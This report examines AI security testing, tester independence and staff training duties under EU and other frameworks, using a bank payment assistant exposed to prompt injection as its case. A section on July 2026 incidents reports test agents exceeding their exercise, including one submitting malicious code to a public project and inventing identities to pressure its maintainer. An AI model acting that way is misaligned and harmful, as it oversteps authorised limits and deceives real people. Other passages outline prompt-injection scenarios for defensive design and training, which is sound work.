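Testing an AI system well takes knowledge of both conventional security and machine learning. A penetration tester might notice that the bank's payment program accepts requests from any internal computer, but they might also try a planted instruction once, see it fail and record a pass, without realising that the model could obey it on the next attempt. A machine learning researcher would repeat and vary the attack, but might never look at the payment program. Few people are expert in both fields, so the bank will probably need a team.

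Existing qualifications cover conventional security testing better than the testing of AI models. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires certain financial companies to undergo advanced penetration tests that imitate real attackers. Their outside testers must have proven expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red teaming, and must carry professional indemnity insurance. They must also be certified by an accreditation body or follow a formal code of conduct. Significant banks in the euro area cannot use their own staff for these tests. DORA does not require any knowledge of machine learning, so a fully qualified tester could still be a poor choice for testing an AI assistant.

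The European think tank interface recommended that the AI Office set up an accreditation scheme for evaluators of general-purpose models, covering their competence, independence and integrity. Accreditation would help buyers who cannot judge a tester's skill. But it could go out of date quickly, because a tester who qualified on the attacks of 2025 may know little about those of 2027. A practical examination on an unfamiliar system, repeated every year or two, would be better evidence of skill than a written test.

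Counts of participants give a rough idea of how many capable testers there are. Singapore's pilot attracted 16 specialist firms, and the international network of government institutes has ten members, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Neither figure measures how many teams could test a banking agent next month, because some of those institutes do little security testing and some firms certainly joined neither group.

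### The July 2026 test and the need for containment

Even a highly skilled tester can do harm. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise for AI agents 122 times on a simulated network, using seven models. This was a capability evaluation, meant to show what a capable attacker could achieve, so AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and allowed internet access.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes ten runs in which agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

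The activity began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on the 28th, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of the test environment. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not finish the exercise without going out of bounds, but agents also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were sound.

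A hired testing company made a different mistake in the four incidents that METR is now investigating. It built all four exercises and told Claude that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The earliest incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found none of them until July and August. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that two of the organisations whose systems the models entered had not noticed either.

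An expert government institute and a specialist company both failed at ordinary network security despite their knowledge of AI. This is a good reason to require expertise in both AI and network security.

By October AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that it could resume most of its evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of anyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking:

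- Isolate the test from the internet by default, and check the isolation before every evaluation.
- Confirm that the model can complete the task by permitted means.
- State in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

Australian government guidance of 12 November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, adds that operators should rehearse an emergency shutdown and use credentials that they can revoke quickly. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. A prompt that forbids internet access, for example, does not block the connection. AISI (2026) likewise concluded in October that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

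The bank's test copy of the assistant needs the same isolation. Before hiring a testing firm, the bank should ask how the firm isolates its tests, who watches them and who can stop them.

Containment rules make testing less independent if the company under test writes them. Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models after the incidents and resumed them once testers had new rules to follow. The pause was justified, but another developer could use the same power to delay a test it expected to fail. It would be better if a regulator or standards body wrote such rules.

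### Should independence be compulsory?

The best argument for compulsory independence is that companies can misjudge their own products even when they are trying to be honest. On 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were simulated. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and their actions reckless, and that it had relied too heavily on what they said they believed. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but a company about to launch a product may not re-examine its first conclusion. An outside tester has less reason to accept an explanation because it suits the company.

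Charnock and colleagues add that independent testers bring different methods and make it harder for a developer to publish only its best results. This holds only if the testers can publish, or at least report to someone other than the client. If the bank's software firm hires a tester and owns the report, it can leave out any findings it dislikes.

In March 2025, when the EU's Code was still a draft, industry bodies called its external risk assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The complaint is weak coming from the largest developers, but a small software firm could not afford an outside test after every change to its assistant. A sensible rule would require an outside test before the first release and whenever the system gains a dangerous new permission, and let internal testers do the remaining tests.

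Confidentiality is a more serious objection. Testers with deep access could leak trade secrets or ways round a model's safeguards, and those who work for several developers may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest remedies from other industries, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and non-disclosure agreements. Developers can also let testers study a model's internals through a controlled interface without handing over the model. These measures take staff time, but banks and drug companies already use similar ones. Charnock and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks because companies already volunteer for outside assessments. Those companies choose to give only limited access, so their volunteering is weak evidence that the benefits of the deeper access they refuse would outweigh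 the drawbacks.

The shortage of testers is the hardest objection to answer. If a law forced thousands of companies to hire independent testers at once, many would get a hurried check from an unqualified firm, and their customers would trust it too much. interface accepted that the market was young, but argued that a firm requirement would give new testing organisations the certainty they need to enter it. It proposed outside assessment by default, with an exemption only when a four-week search finds nobody qualified. The Code's exemption for "reasonable efforts" serves the same purpose, but a fixed search period is better because a developer can't claim after a brief search that nobody was available.

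### Permission and protection for researchers

A hired tester has the client's permission, which matters because breaking into a computer system without authorisation is a crime in most countries. But the bank can authorise tests only on its own systems. If the assistant runs on another company's model, the tester may also need that company's consent, since suppliers' terms often forbid trying to bypass safeguards. Neither company can consent on behalf of third parties the tests affect. GitHub, where the agents acted in July, confirmed that some of their actions broke its terms of service.

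People who test without an invitation face more legal risk. Suppose a customer suspects that text in a payment reference can mislead the bank's assistant, and checks by sending a few pence between their own two accounts. The customer has harmed nobody but may have broken the bank's terms, and perhaps the law.

Provision 5.2.2-4 of EN 304 223 helps a little, because it requires developers and system operators to publish a clear vulnerability disclosure policy. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to have one. Such a policy sets out how to report a weakness, but the ETSI provision does not require a company to promise that it won't sue people who report one or close their accounts. The bank could add that promise and a list of the tests it permits.

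The US Department of Justice told its prosecutors in May 2022 not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing researchers, and it fits some kinds of AI research better than others. A system that follows a planted payment instruction plainly has a security flaw, but a jailbreak that produces offensive text may not count as one.

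The EU's July amendments contain a narrow allowance for red teaming. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act bans certain AI systems that can generate child sexual abuse material. According to a recital, the ban should not prevent legitimate red teaming to check whether a system complies, where national law provides a defence. Testers still have to find out whether their own country's law provides one, and the allowance does not cover other kinds of security testing.

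A broader law could protect researchers who use only their own accounts, avoid other people's data and promptly report what they find. A thief who had taken a customer's money would not meet those conditions, which addresses any fear companies may have that thieves would claim to be researchers once caught.

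## What staff and developers must know

A hired tester may see the bank's assistant for only a week or two, while others spend all year building it, deciding what it may do and answering customers' questions about it. Laws and standards therefore also cover what these people should know, but they often do not distinguish between awareness, training and competence. Staff are aware of a threat if they know it exists. Role-specific training teaches them how it affects their own job. They are competent if they can do a particular task well enough, and a careful employer keeps evidence that they can.

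An employer can make staff aware of a risk and train them without making them competent to handle it. A developer building a payment assistant at the software firm might read a bulletin about prompt injection, take a day's course on it, and still put the rule about confirmed payees in the system prompt, where an attacker may get the model to ignore it.

### Principle 1 of EN 304 223

Principle 1 of ETSI's baseline standard is about staff training. It applies mainly to developers, system operators and data custodians, so it covers both the software firm and the bank if they follow the standard.

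| Provision | Verb | Duty | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.1-1 | shall | Include AI security in cyber security training, and review and update it regularly | Training |
| 5.1.1-1.1 | shall | Tailor AI security training to each person's role and responsibilities | Role-specific training |
| 5.1.1-2 | shall | Require all staff to keep up with AI-related threats and, where available, proposed mitigations | Awareness |
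| 5.1.1-2.1 | should | Send these updates through several channels, such as bulletins and newsletters | Awareness |
| 5.1.1-2.2 | shall | Train developers in secure coding and system design specific to AI | Role-specific training |

Principle 1 has four "shalls" in five provisions, which makes it firmer than Principle 9, the principle on testing, which has two in six. But it is just as loose about content. It sets no number of hours and no list of topics, and it doesn't require anyone to show, through a test or otherwise, that they learned something. The software firm could meet 5.1.1-2.2 with an afternoon course that never mentions prompt injection, as long as the course was about preventing vulnerabilities in AI models and the software around them.

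The awareness duty covers all staff, including a cashier who never touches the assistant. This wide scope makes sense because employees also bring AI tools to work on their own initiative. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) surveyed public bodies for its *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), and respondents named ungoverned use of AI tools as a current concern. A cashier who pastes a customer's letter into a chatbot may also be pasting in instructions planted in the letter.

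Provision 5.1.1-2.2 probably applies more widely than it first seems. Elsewhere the standard uses "Developers", with a capital letter, for organisations that create or adapt AI systems, but here the word is lowercase and evidently means the people who write the software. The bank therefore has to train its own programmers if they connect the assistant to its payment system, even if it bought the assistant from someone else.

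### Courses that leave out prompt injection

The software firm cannot assume that a course on building AI systems will cover prompt injection, the assistant's main weakness. Many such courses include a module on it, "but crucially, not all", according to David C, who gives no figures. The firm can easily check the syllabus before it pays. There are also courses on prompt injection alone.

A firm cannot assume that its experienced staff understand prompt injection. According to David C, even experienced web developers do not understand it well, and many security professionals with a background in web applications assume it resembles SQL injection. They may waste time looking for a fix as reliable as the one for SQL injection, so a good course would correct this mistake early.

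Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a more detailed syllabus than ETSI, in non-binding guidance for high-risk systems. AESIA's *Cybersecurity guideline* lists minimum topics for the provider's staff:

- why security matters throughout an AI system's life
- poisoning of training data
- leaks of information or code, and tampering
- adversarial attacks, including those relevant to the particular system
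- flaws in models and secure configuration
- access control

The list does not name prompt injection, so a trainer who copies its headings could spend the whole session on altered images. A trainer who considers which attacks are relevant to a language model will include prompt injection.

The guidance is better on who needs which training. AESIA suggests basic awareness for staff in general and deeper training for those who work on the data, the model or the software, and adds that data scientists and machine learning experts may have to pass tests or obtain certificates. The provider should also write training material for the deployer. At the deployer, everyone who interacts directly with the system should learn about its vulnerabilities, and those who configure or administer it should also learn about secure configuration and flaws in models. If the software firm followed this advice,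 the bank would not have to work out what its staff should know about the firm's product.

### The old and new Article 4 of the AI Act

Article 4 of the AI Act binds providers and deployers of any AI system, whether or not it is high-risk. According to *AI literacy* (2025), from the legal blog Data Protection Report, the original AI literacy duty applied from 2 February 2025. The European Union replaced it with a weaker duty from 27 July 2026.

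| | Old Article 4 | New Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies must do | Take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |
| Level required | "Sufficient", with no definition | No specific level for any individual |
| Whose literacy | Staff, and others who operate and use AI on the company's behalf | The same |
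| What public authorities must do | Nothing under this article | Support companies, publish practical examples and adopt recommendations |

The old duty required a company only to do its best, so the new sentence about not guaranteeing a level for any individual changes less than it seems to. Removing the word "sufficient" matters more. Under the old text, an authority could compare the bank's training with the demands of the job and find it inadequate. Now it can mainly ask whether the bank took measures that help people learn. A bank that showed its staff one short general video might argue that it had. The authority could reply that the measures must still take account of the context in which staff use the system, and this system can request payments.

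The penalties for breaching Article 4 of the AI Act are also uncertain. The Act sets no specific fine for this breach, so any penalty depends on national law.

#### Why the EU changed it

The European Union gave two main reasons for amending the strict duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Stakeholders had reported that the duty did not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and data indicated that it made compliance more burdensome, especially for smaller companies. The amending regulation also states that companies should treat AI literacy as a priority regardless of legal duties and sanctions.

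An earlier draft from February, the Council of the European Union's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), would have gone much further by removing the companies' duty and requiring the Commission and member states to encourage them instead. It called the general duty "ineffective" because one solution could not suit everyone. The final regulation kept a duty on companies and dropped that claim. AI Campus, a German learning platform, welcomed the result in *EU AI Act* (2026), but it offers courses to help companies comply with Article 4, so it had an interest in keeping the duty.

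The argument about burden is convincing for a hairdresser who uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but much less so for a firm that connects a language model to people's bank accounts. The EU chose one weaker standard for everybody, when it could have relaxed the duty only for small companies with harmless uses and kept "sufficient" for the rest. The point about treating literacy as a priority is also weak, because a company with a launch deadline may have other priorities.

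The *AI literacy workplace framework* from the think tank interface reports that there is no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 requires. This is a problem for both versions of the article. With nearly a quarter of European workers now using AI for work tasks, interface fears that inadequately trained staff may be using systems that can have serious consequences. Supporters of the amendment could instead argue that it was unreasonable to demand a level of literacy nobody knew how to reach. The lack of evidence does not show that the programmes fail, but it leaves a bank with little basis for choosing a course.

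The promised public help may not fill this gap for developers. The European Union names two frameworks that authorities could use, one on citizens' digital skills and one on AI literacy in primary and secondary schools. Neither seems likely to help someone write a secure payment assistant. The February draft also listed a framework for organisations, which sounds more suitable, but the final text omits it.

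#### Does it cover developers?

Article 4 covers a company's "staff and other persons dealing with the operation and use of AI systems". All staff are covered if "dealing with the operation and use of AI systems" describes only the "other persons". If it also describes the staff, a programmer who finishes the assistant before anyone uses it might fall outside the duty.

The broader reading is more convincing because Article 4 applies to providers, whose staff mostly build systems, and a duty that left out builders would achieve little there. Recital 20 of the AI Act also mentions understanding how to apply technical elements correctly during development. The law firm CMS appears to treat developers as covered. Its *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act* suggests that companies can assume experienced AI developers already have basic literacy, though they may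 need regular updates on new functions, rules and emerging risks.

That assumption is reasonable for general understanding of AI but risky for security, because many experienced people misunderstand prompt injection. The software firm should check what its senior developers know instead of excusing them from the course.

If the bank hires an outside call centre to help customers with the assistant, those workers are "other persons" who operate or use the system on the bank's behalf, so the bank must support their AI literacy too.

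#### Does literacy include security?

The AI Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The definition does not mention attacks, but people need to know that text written by a stranger might influence an AI assistant before they can make an informed decision to let it move money. Their AI literacy must therefore include some knowledge of security.

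The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*, written under the old Article 4, also advises companies to fit their measures to the risks of their systems and to each group's knowledge. It says extra measures might be relevant for high-risk systems, so that employees know how to avoid or reduce the risks. It also warns that asking staff to read the instructions for use may be "ineffective and insufficient" in many cases. This advice is still good, even though the law no longer requires a sufficient level of AI literacy.

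Article 4 is unlikely to require training in secure coding. The software firm could probably comply by giving staff a course on what language models are, when they make mistakes and how to question their answers. Its developers would still need the training described in Provision 5.1.1-2.2 of EN 304 223, a voluntary standard.

#### Competence for high-risk systems

For high-risk systems, Article 26(2) of the AI Act sets a stricter rule, requiring deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank using the CV screener would need a recruiter who could recognise a suspicious ranking and was allowed to overrule it. Article 9 also requires the provider to consider what technical knowledge and training it can expect deployers to have, and to train them where appropriate.

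The Council of the European Union said in its February draft that the changes to Article 4 would not affect these duties. The final recital omits this statement, but both articles remain in the Act. They apply to recruitment from December 2027, and neither covers the payment assistant.

### Evidence of competence under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023), the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is voluntary but requires more proof than EN 304 223. Under clause 7.2, an organisation must decide what competence people need if their work affects its AI performance, ensure that they have it through education, training or experience, and keep documents as evidence. If someone falls short, the organisation can train, mentor or reassign them, or hire somebody else, and must then evaluate whether that worked.

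A separate control, A.4.6, covers documenting the competences of the people who develop, deploy, operate, maintain and verify AI systems, among other tasks. Organisations do not have to use every control in that annex and may design their own.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a weak basis for this training because it barely covers the subject. Clause 7.3 requires people to be aware of the organisation's AI policy, their own contribution to the management system and the consequences of not conforming to it, but does not mention security threats. A bank could meet that clause with staff who had never heard of prompt injection, unless its own analysis of risks and competence showed that they needed to know about it.

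The two standards therefore complement each other. ETSI EN 304 223 requires organisations to teach AI security but not to check that anyone learned it. ISO/IEC 42001 requires evidence of competence without specifying the subject, so the bank could use it to decide what to record and use EN 304 223 to choose what to teach.

Following ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. According to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act. European standards writers therefore produced a quality management standard, EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC published in July 2026. Smith adds that the draft included notes for organisations that already used ISO/IEC 42001 and a comparison of how the two standards are structured, so a company may be able to reuse some of its records.

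The draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), adds little about staff. Its Annex B, "Recommended organizational controls", has headings on an AI management system, good software engineering practice and AI in an organisation's information security management. None of the headings mentions training, though such management systems usually include it. The annex is informative, so it gives advice but sets no requirements. A provider could presumably meet the standard without training anybody, if its technical work was good enough.

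### What managers must learn

Managers need some of this knowledge because they approve budgets, launch dates and risks. Under the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity in essential and important sectors, member states must require members of management bodies in those sectors to take training. The training should enable them to identify risks and assess how their organisation manages them. Member states must also encourage these organisations to offer similar training to employees regularly.

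NIS2 is a directive, so it applies to boards through national law, which can take time to pass. When NCSC-IE published its assessment in 2026, the Irish act that would put NIS2 into force was still pending. The directive's training article also does not mention AI, so a board could complete a course on ransomware and stolen passwords and still approve an AI assistant that can send payments to anyone.

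For banks, DORA's more specific rules replace NIS2's rules on managing cyber risk. DORA requires board members to keep their knowledge of IT risks up to date, including through regular training. It also requires security awareness and resilience training for all employees and senior managers, at a level that suits their jobs. This duty is already in force and applies whether or not a system is high-risk, so it is probably the bank's firmest legal reason to train its staff about the assistant.

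### NIST's advice on roles and training

In the United States, NIST's voluntary framework for secure software development advises organisations to define security roles, train people for them and periodically review their proficiency. Its July 2024 supplement on generative AI adds that role-based training should cover AI models' vulnerabilities, the threats to them and possible mitigations. It also recommends that leaders commit to secure development practices for AI models.

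Reviewing proficiency is the useful part, because EN 304 223 has no equivalent. NIST does not specify how well a developer should perform, so the software firm would have to set its own standard, as it does with the thresholds for testing the assistant.

### The bank assistant's team

The table shows one way to apply these documents to a payment assistant, since none of them sets out what each person working on one should know about prompt injection. The developer and the model engineer, who chooses and adapts the model, would probably work for the software firm, while the product owner and support staff would work for the bank.

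| Role | What to know about prompt injection | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Product owner | It cannot be eliminated, and each new permission or source of text can make it worse | Written decisions on new features, with the worst outcome and any retest ordered |
| Application developer | No prompt or filter reliably separates instructions from data, so limits on actions belong in ordinary code | A marked design exercise and reviews of the developer's own code |
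| Model engineer | Training can reduce successful attacks but not rule them out, and a new model version may be weaker | Test results for each version, with the number and type of attacks |
| Security tester | Attacks arrive through data as well as the chat window, and one failed attempt proves little | Results from a practice system with known weaknesses |
| Support staff | A stranger's text can make the assistant mislead a customer, and its explanation may be false | Results of simulated calls and the reports they passed on |

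**The product owner** should follow David C's advice and be wary of suppliers who claim to "stop" prompt injection, but does not need to know how a model processes tokens. If a colleague proposes that the assistant should also read bills that customers photograph, a competent product owner would see that this lets more strangers give the model text, and would order a new test before agreeing. One who treats the change as an ordinary feature needs more training, even if they hold certificates. The product owner can prepare the decision on the remaining risk, but ISO/IEC 42001 requires designated management to approve it.

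**The application developer** has the most to learn, because what a successful prompt injection can do depends on mistakes in the surrounding code. To test the developer, a reviewer could present a design in which the assistant reads payment references and can also change a customer's address. A competent developer would notice that a stranger could write a payment reference that causes the assistant to change the address, and would either remove that tool or have an ordinary program check each request. The developer should also know to log failed attempts to use tools. Reviews of everyday code are better evidence than this exercise, because people are more careful when they know they are being assessed.

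**The model engineer** is most likely to be misled by a good score. If a new version resists every attack on a fixed list, the engineer should ask whether anyone adapted the attacks to it and whether it still completes ordinary tasks. A short note with each new version would show whether the engineer had asked. The engineer also needs to tell the application developer when a model's resistance has changed, because the developer may have chosen the assistant's permissions based on the old version.

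**The security tester** can practise on a copy of the assistant in which a colleague has planted several weaknesses. At least one should appear only after repeated attempts, so a tester who gives up after the first failure will miss it. The record should list the weaknesses the tester found and those they missed. The bank can ask a hired tester for similar evidence.

**Support staff** are often the first to hear about a prompt injection, though the customer is unlikely to call it that. The customer may say that the assistant told them to pay a bill they do not recognise. The employee should tell the customer not to approve the payment, then save the conversation and pass the case to the security team. The employee should not ask the assistant whether the bill is real, because the injected text may still be influencing its answers, and should be careful about pasting the conversation into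 another AI tool, which might follow the same instructions. A trainer can test all of this in a ten-minute simulated call.

EN 304 223 also recommends that organisations encourage employees to report possible security risks in AI systems. This matters most for support staff, who may hesitate to bother engineers about one odd answer from a system.

#### Keeping the records current

An attendance list shows only that someone attended the training or opened the video. The records in the table are better evidence because they show people doing their jobs, though they don't prove that the training caused their performance. Each record should include the date and the version of the assistant it concerns, because a developer who passed an exercise when the assistant could only read transactions has not shown that they can build one that makes payments. Changes to the assistant and new types of attack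 are both reasons to repeat the training, and ETSI requires organisations to update their AI security training content regularly.

In a small software firm, one person may be both application developer and model engineer, and would need the knowledge in both rows. Some organisations will struggle to fill the roles. NCSC-IE found that Irish public bodies consistently had difficulty getting staff with the skills to manage AI security risks, and that training frameworks were among the help they most wanted. A firm that can't fill a role can hire a contractor, which ISO/IEC accepts as a way to acquire competence. If it can't find one, it should launch the assistant without access to payments.

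## Whether security training changes what developers do

A duty to train developers is worthwhile only if trained developers build safer systems. Nobody seems to have tested whether training helps developers build systems that resist prompt injection. The closest evidence comes from interviews with developers, programming experiments and large trials of anti-phishing courses, and most of it is discouraging about general awareness training.

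### What developers know about attacks on AI

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who were building AI agents. All had already worked on reducing their agents' risks, so they probably knew more about those risks than most developers. Fourteen were concerned about agents leaking confidential or personal information, and ten about attacks on, or damage to, the systems an agent can reach. Few developers mentioned prompt injection. One, whose agent handled bank transactions, wanted protection from it at "every step". The interviewers did not test anyone's knowledge of prompt injection, so the others may have known about it too.

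Some of these developers knew that a safeguard was weak and relied on it anyway. They typically wrote an agent's limits into its prompt, and eight worried that the agent would break those limits. One said that "the constraints are not really constraints". A developer who puts the bank's payee rule in the system prompt is making the same mistake, but may already know that the agent could break the rule.

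Most of the reasons they gave for leaving risks unaddressed were not about knowledge. Nine said that agents were too new for their organisation to have guidance or expertise, which a course could help with. But 22 mentioned the engineering effort of adding controls, 15 said that some risks belonged to another team, and nine cited time pressure, which a course would not relieve.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals. Those with a background in security were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. This is plausible, but the study ran several statistical tests on only 12 people, so some of the results could be due to chance.

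Older studies had larger samples. Kakkad and colleagues cite interviews at 28 organisations, where most machine learning engineers lacked the skills to secure their systems. They also cite a study of 72 practitioners that found low awareness of threats. *Is Secure Coding Education in the Industry Needed?* (Gasiba and Lechner, 2021) surveyed more than 190 industrial developers about secure coding guidelines and concluded that the industry needed to teach them. All these studies predate the term "prompt injection". David C's warning that experienced web developers misunderstand the attack is credible, but no survey seems to have measured how many do.

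### Security courses and the code people write

Randomised trials of secure-coding courses are hard to find. *Unintentional Security Flaws in Code* (2024) reports one of the closest substitutes, an experiment in which developers attempted ten short functions, tried to secure five other pieces of code using a tool that finds vulnerabilities, and then attempted the original ten again without the tool. They improved more on simple, repetitive flaws, such as failing to check a user's input, than on flaws that depend on the wider program. Some of the improvement may have come from repeating the same functions.

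Prompt injection is closer to the harder kind of flaw, because a developer may not see the problem in any single function.

In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers to build a small web application with user accounts. They told everyone to pay attention to security, and scored the 138 working solutions out of five. Developers with earlier security experience (a course, a certificate or a job) scored 1.95 on average and those without scored 2.20, but the difference was not statistically significant.

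This does not show that courses are useless, because the study counted a short course and years of security work as the same thing and did not assign anyone to take a course. Still, if ordinary security courses had a large and lasting effect, the results should have shown some sign of it. About five more years of general programming experience did raise the odds of passing each security check, by 43% according to the paper's text or 23% according to its table.

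### What the anti-phishing trials found

Employers have tested security training at scale mainly against phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to get someone to click a link or give up a password. The employer typically sends fake phishing emails and shows a page of advice to anyone who clicks.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) and *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) compared trained employees with a control group that got no advice. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reproduced earlier research. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed a university's records instead of running a trial.

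| Study | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | US healthcare provider, over 19,500 employees, 8 months | Training lowered the average failure rate by only 2% |
| Lain and colleagues | Large company, over 14,000 employees, 15 months | Training did not help, and could make people more likely to fall for phishing |
| Rozema and Davis | US financial technology firm, 12,511 people | Training was ineffective |
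| Hydari and colleagues | University, 19,341 employees, 17 campaigns from 2016 to 2020 | Clicking and seeing the advice raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points |

Ho and colleagues also found no link between how recently employees had taken the mandatory annual security course and whether they clicked. The choice of email mattered far more than training did, since some fake emails fooled 1% or 2% of recipients and others more than 30%.

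The results were poor partly because people barely looked at the advice. More than half of the visits to the training page ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of users finished the material. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The design of the advice page may also matter. Hydari and colleagues found that the rise in clicking largely disappeared when the page appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails.

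Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) reviewed 69 studies of cyber security training. Training improved knowledge and attitudes by 1.02 standard deviations, a large effect, but behaviour by only 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80. An employer who checks a course with a quiz is therefore likely to overestimate what it achieves. Ho and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which even the gains on quizzes had disappeared after four or five months.

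#### How far this applies to AI development

These results apply best to people whose job resembles reading email. The bulletins on AI threats that EN 304 223 recommends for all staff, and training people to approve an agent's actions one by one, will probably have little effect. An employee has to recognise every deception while busy with something else, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

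A developer deciding whether an AI assistant may pay strangers is in a better position than an employee judging a phishing email. The developer makes the decision once, has time to think, and can have a colleague check it. Security training could work much better for developers than anti-phishing courses do for employees, but the phishing trials can't show whether it does.

More encouragingly, Lain and colleagues also found that warnings attached to suspicious emails worked well, and that employees' reports quickly exposed new phishing campaigns without overloading the company. The success of employee reporting is a good reason to teach the bank's support staff to report odd answers, even if they could never recognise a prompt injection themselves.

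#### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tested whether any course, or any legal duty to train, reduces successful prompt injections. In a fairly simple experiment, employers could choose at random which developers take a course first, then give everyone the same design task three months later. If 30% of untrained developers would put the payee rule in ordinary code and the course raised this to 60%, an experiment with about 42 developers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is too many developers for a small software firm, but several firms together, or a standards body, could run the experiment.

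### How many organisations train their staff

Only 19% of British businesses and 21% of charities had given staff any cyber security training in the previous 12 months, according to the UK Government's *Visual summary of key findings from the cyber security labour market survey* (2025). The share that covered AI security cannot be higher and is probably much lower. The summary also reports that 27% of businesses had a board member responsible for cyber security, down from 38% in 2021.

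There seems to be no official figure for the shortage of people with AI security skills, though Irish public bodies told their national cyber security centre that such staff were hard to get. The UK Government's 2026 study, *Mapping of the AI and software security services market*, counts 111 providers of AI security, up from 66 in 2025, but it does not show how many of them could teach a developer to build a safe payment assistant.

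### When AI writes the code

Much of the evidence on secure coding is about code that people write themselves. Many developers now tell an AI tool what they want and review the code it produces, so they need to know what to ask for and what to look for.

Published figures on flaws in AI-written code vary widely. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites an early experiment in which about 40% of 1,689 programs written by GitHub Copilot were vulnerable, and a later benchmark in which roughly half of the working server programs were exploitable. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study of public projects in which 12.1% of 7,703 files attributed to AI had at least one detectable weakness. The experiments used tasks chosen to bring out security flaws, which probably explains much of the gap. The figures also come from older models, so they are a poor guide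 to how often today's tools make mistakes.

AI tools also introduce flaws in work meant to improve security. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 security-related changes that AI agents had proposed to software projects and found recurring weaknesses, including injection flaws.

#### People who know about security but don't ask for it

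For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional engineers about security, then watched 14 of them do a coding task with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least 12 didn't mention security in their first prompt (the paper also gives the figure as all 14), although they had just discussed it. Only two caught flaws that the task had not mentioned. One noticed that the new code let any user edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and it identified one the engineer had not thought of.

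The number is small and the task had no real consequences, so the engineers may be more careful at work. But Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) found much the same in a larger experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*. They gave 44 professional developers two programming tasks, one with Copilot and one without, and warned them that security would be assessed. Copilot raised the share of working solutions to the harder task from 45% to 91%. No solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot, and only two developers deliberately mentioned security in their prompts. Only four of the 44 said afterwards that their solution to the easier task was insecure.

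Many of these people already knew about vulnerabilities, so a lecture on them would not fix this. They needed the habit of asking for secure code. Mousavi and colleagues tested such a habit by adding a request to the end of 38 saved conversations for Copilot to improve the code according to good security practice. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of an insecure connection standard and 42% of cases in which the program failed to check which server it was connected to. It suggested no fixes for three other kinds of flaw.

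#### Who reviews the code

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects and found that 61% had no review. Because projects differ a great deal, this figure does not by itself show that developers neglect AI-written code. In projects that received changes from both people and AI agents, 71% of the AI's changes had a review, compared with 65% of those by people.

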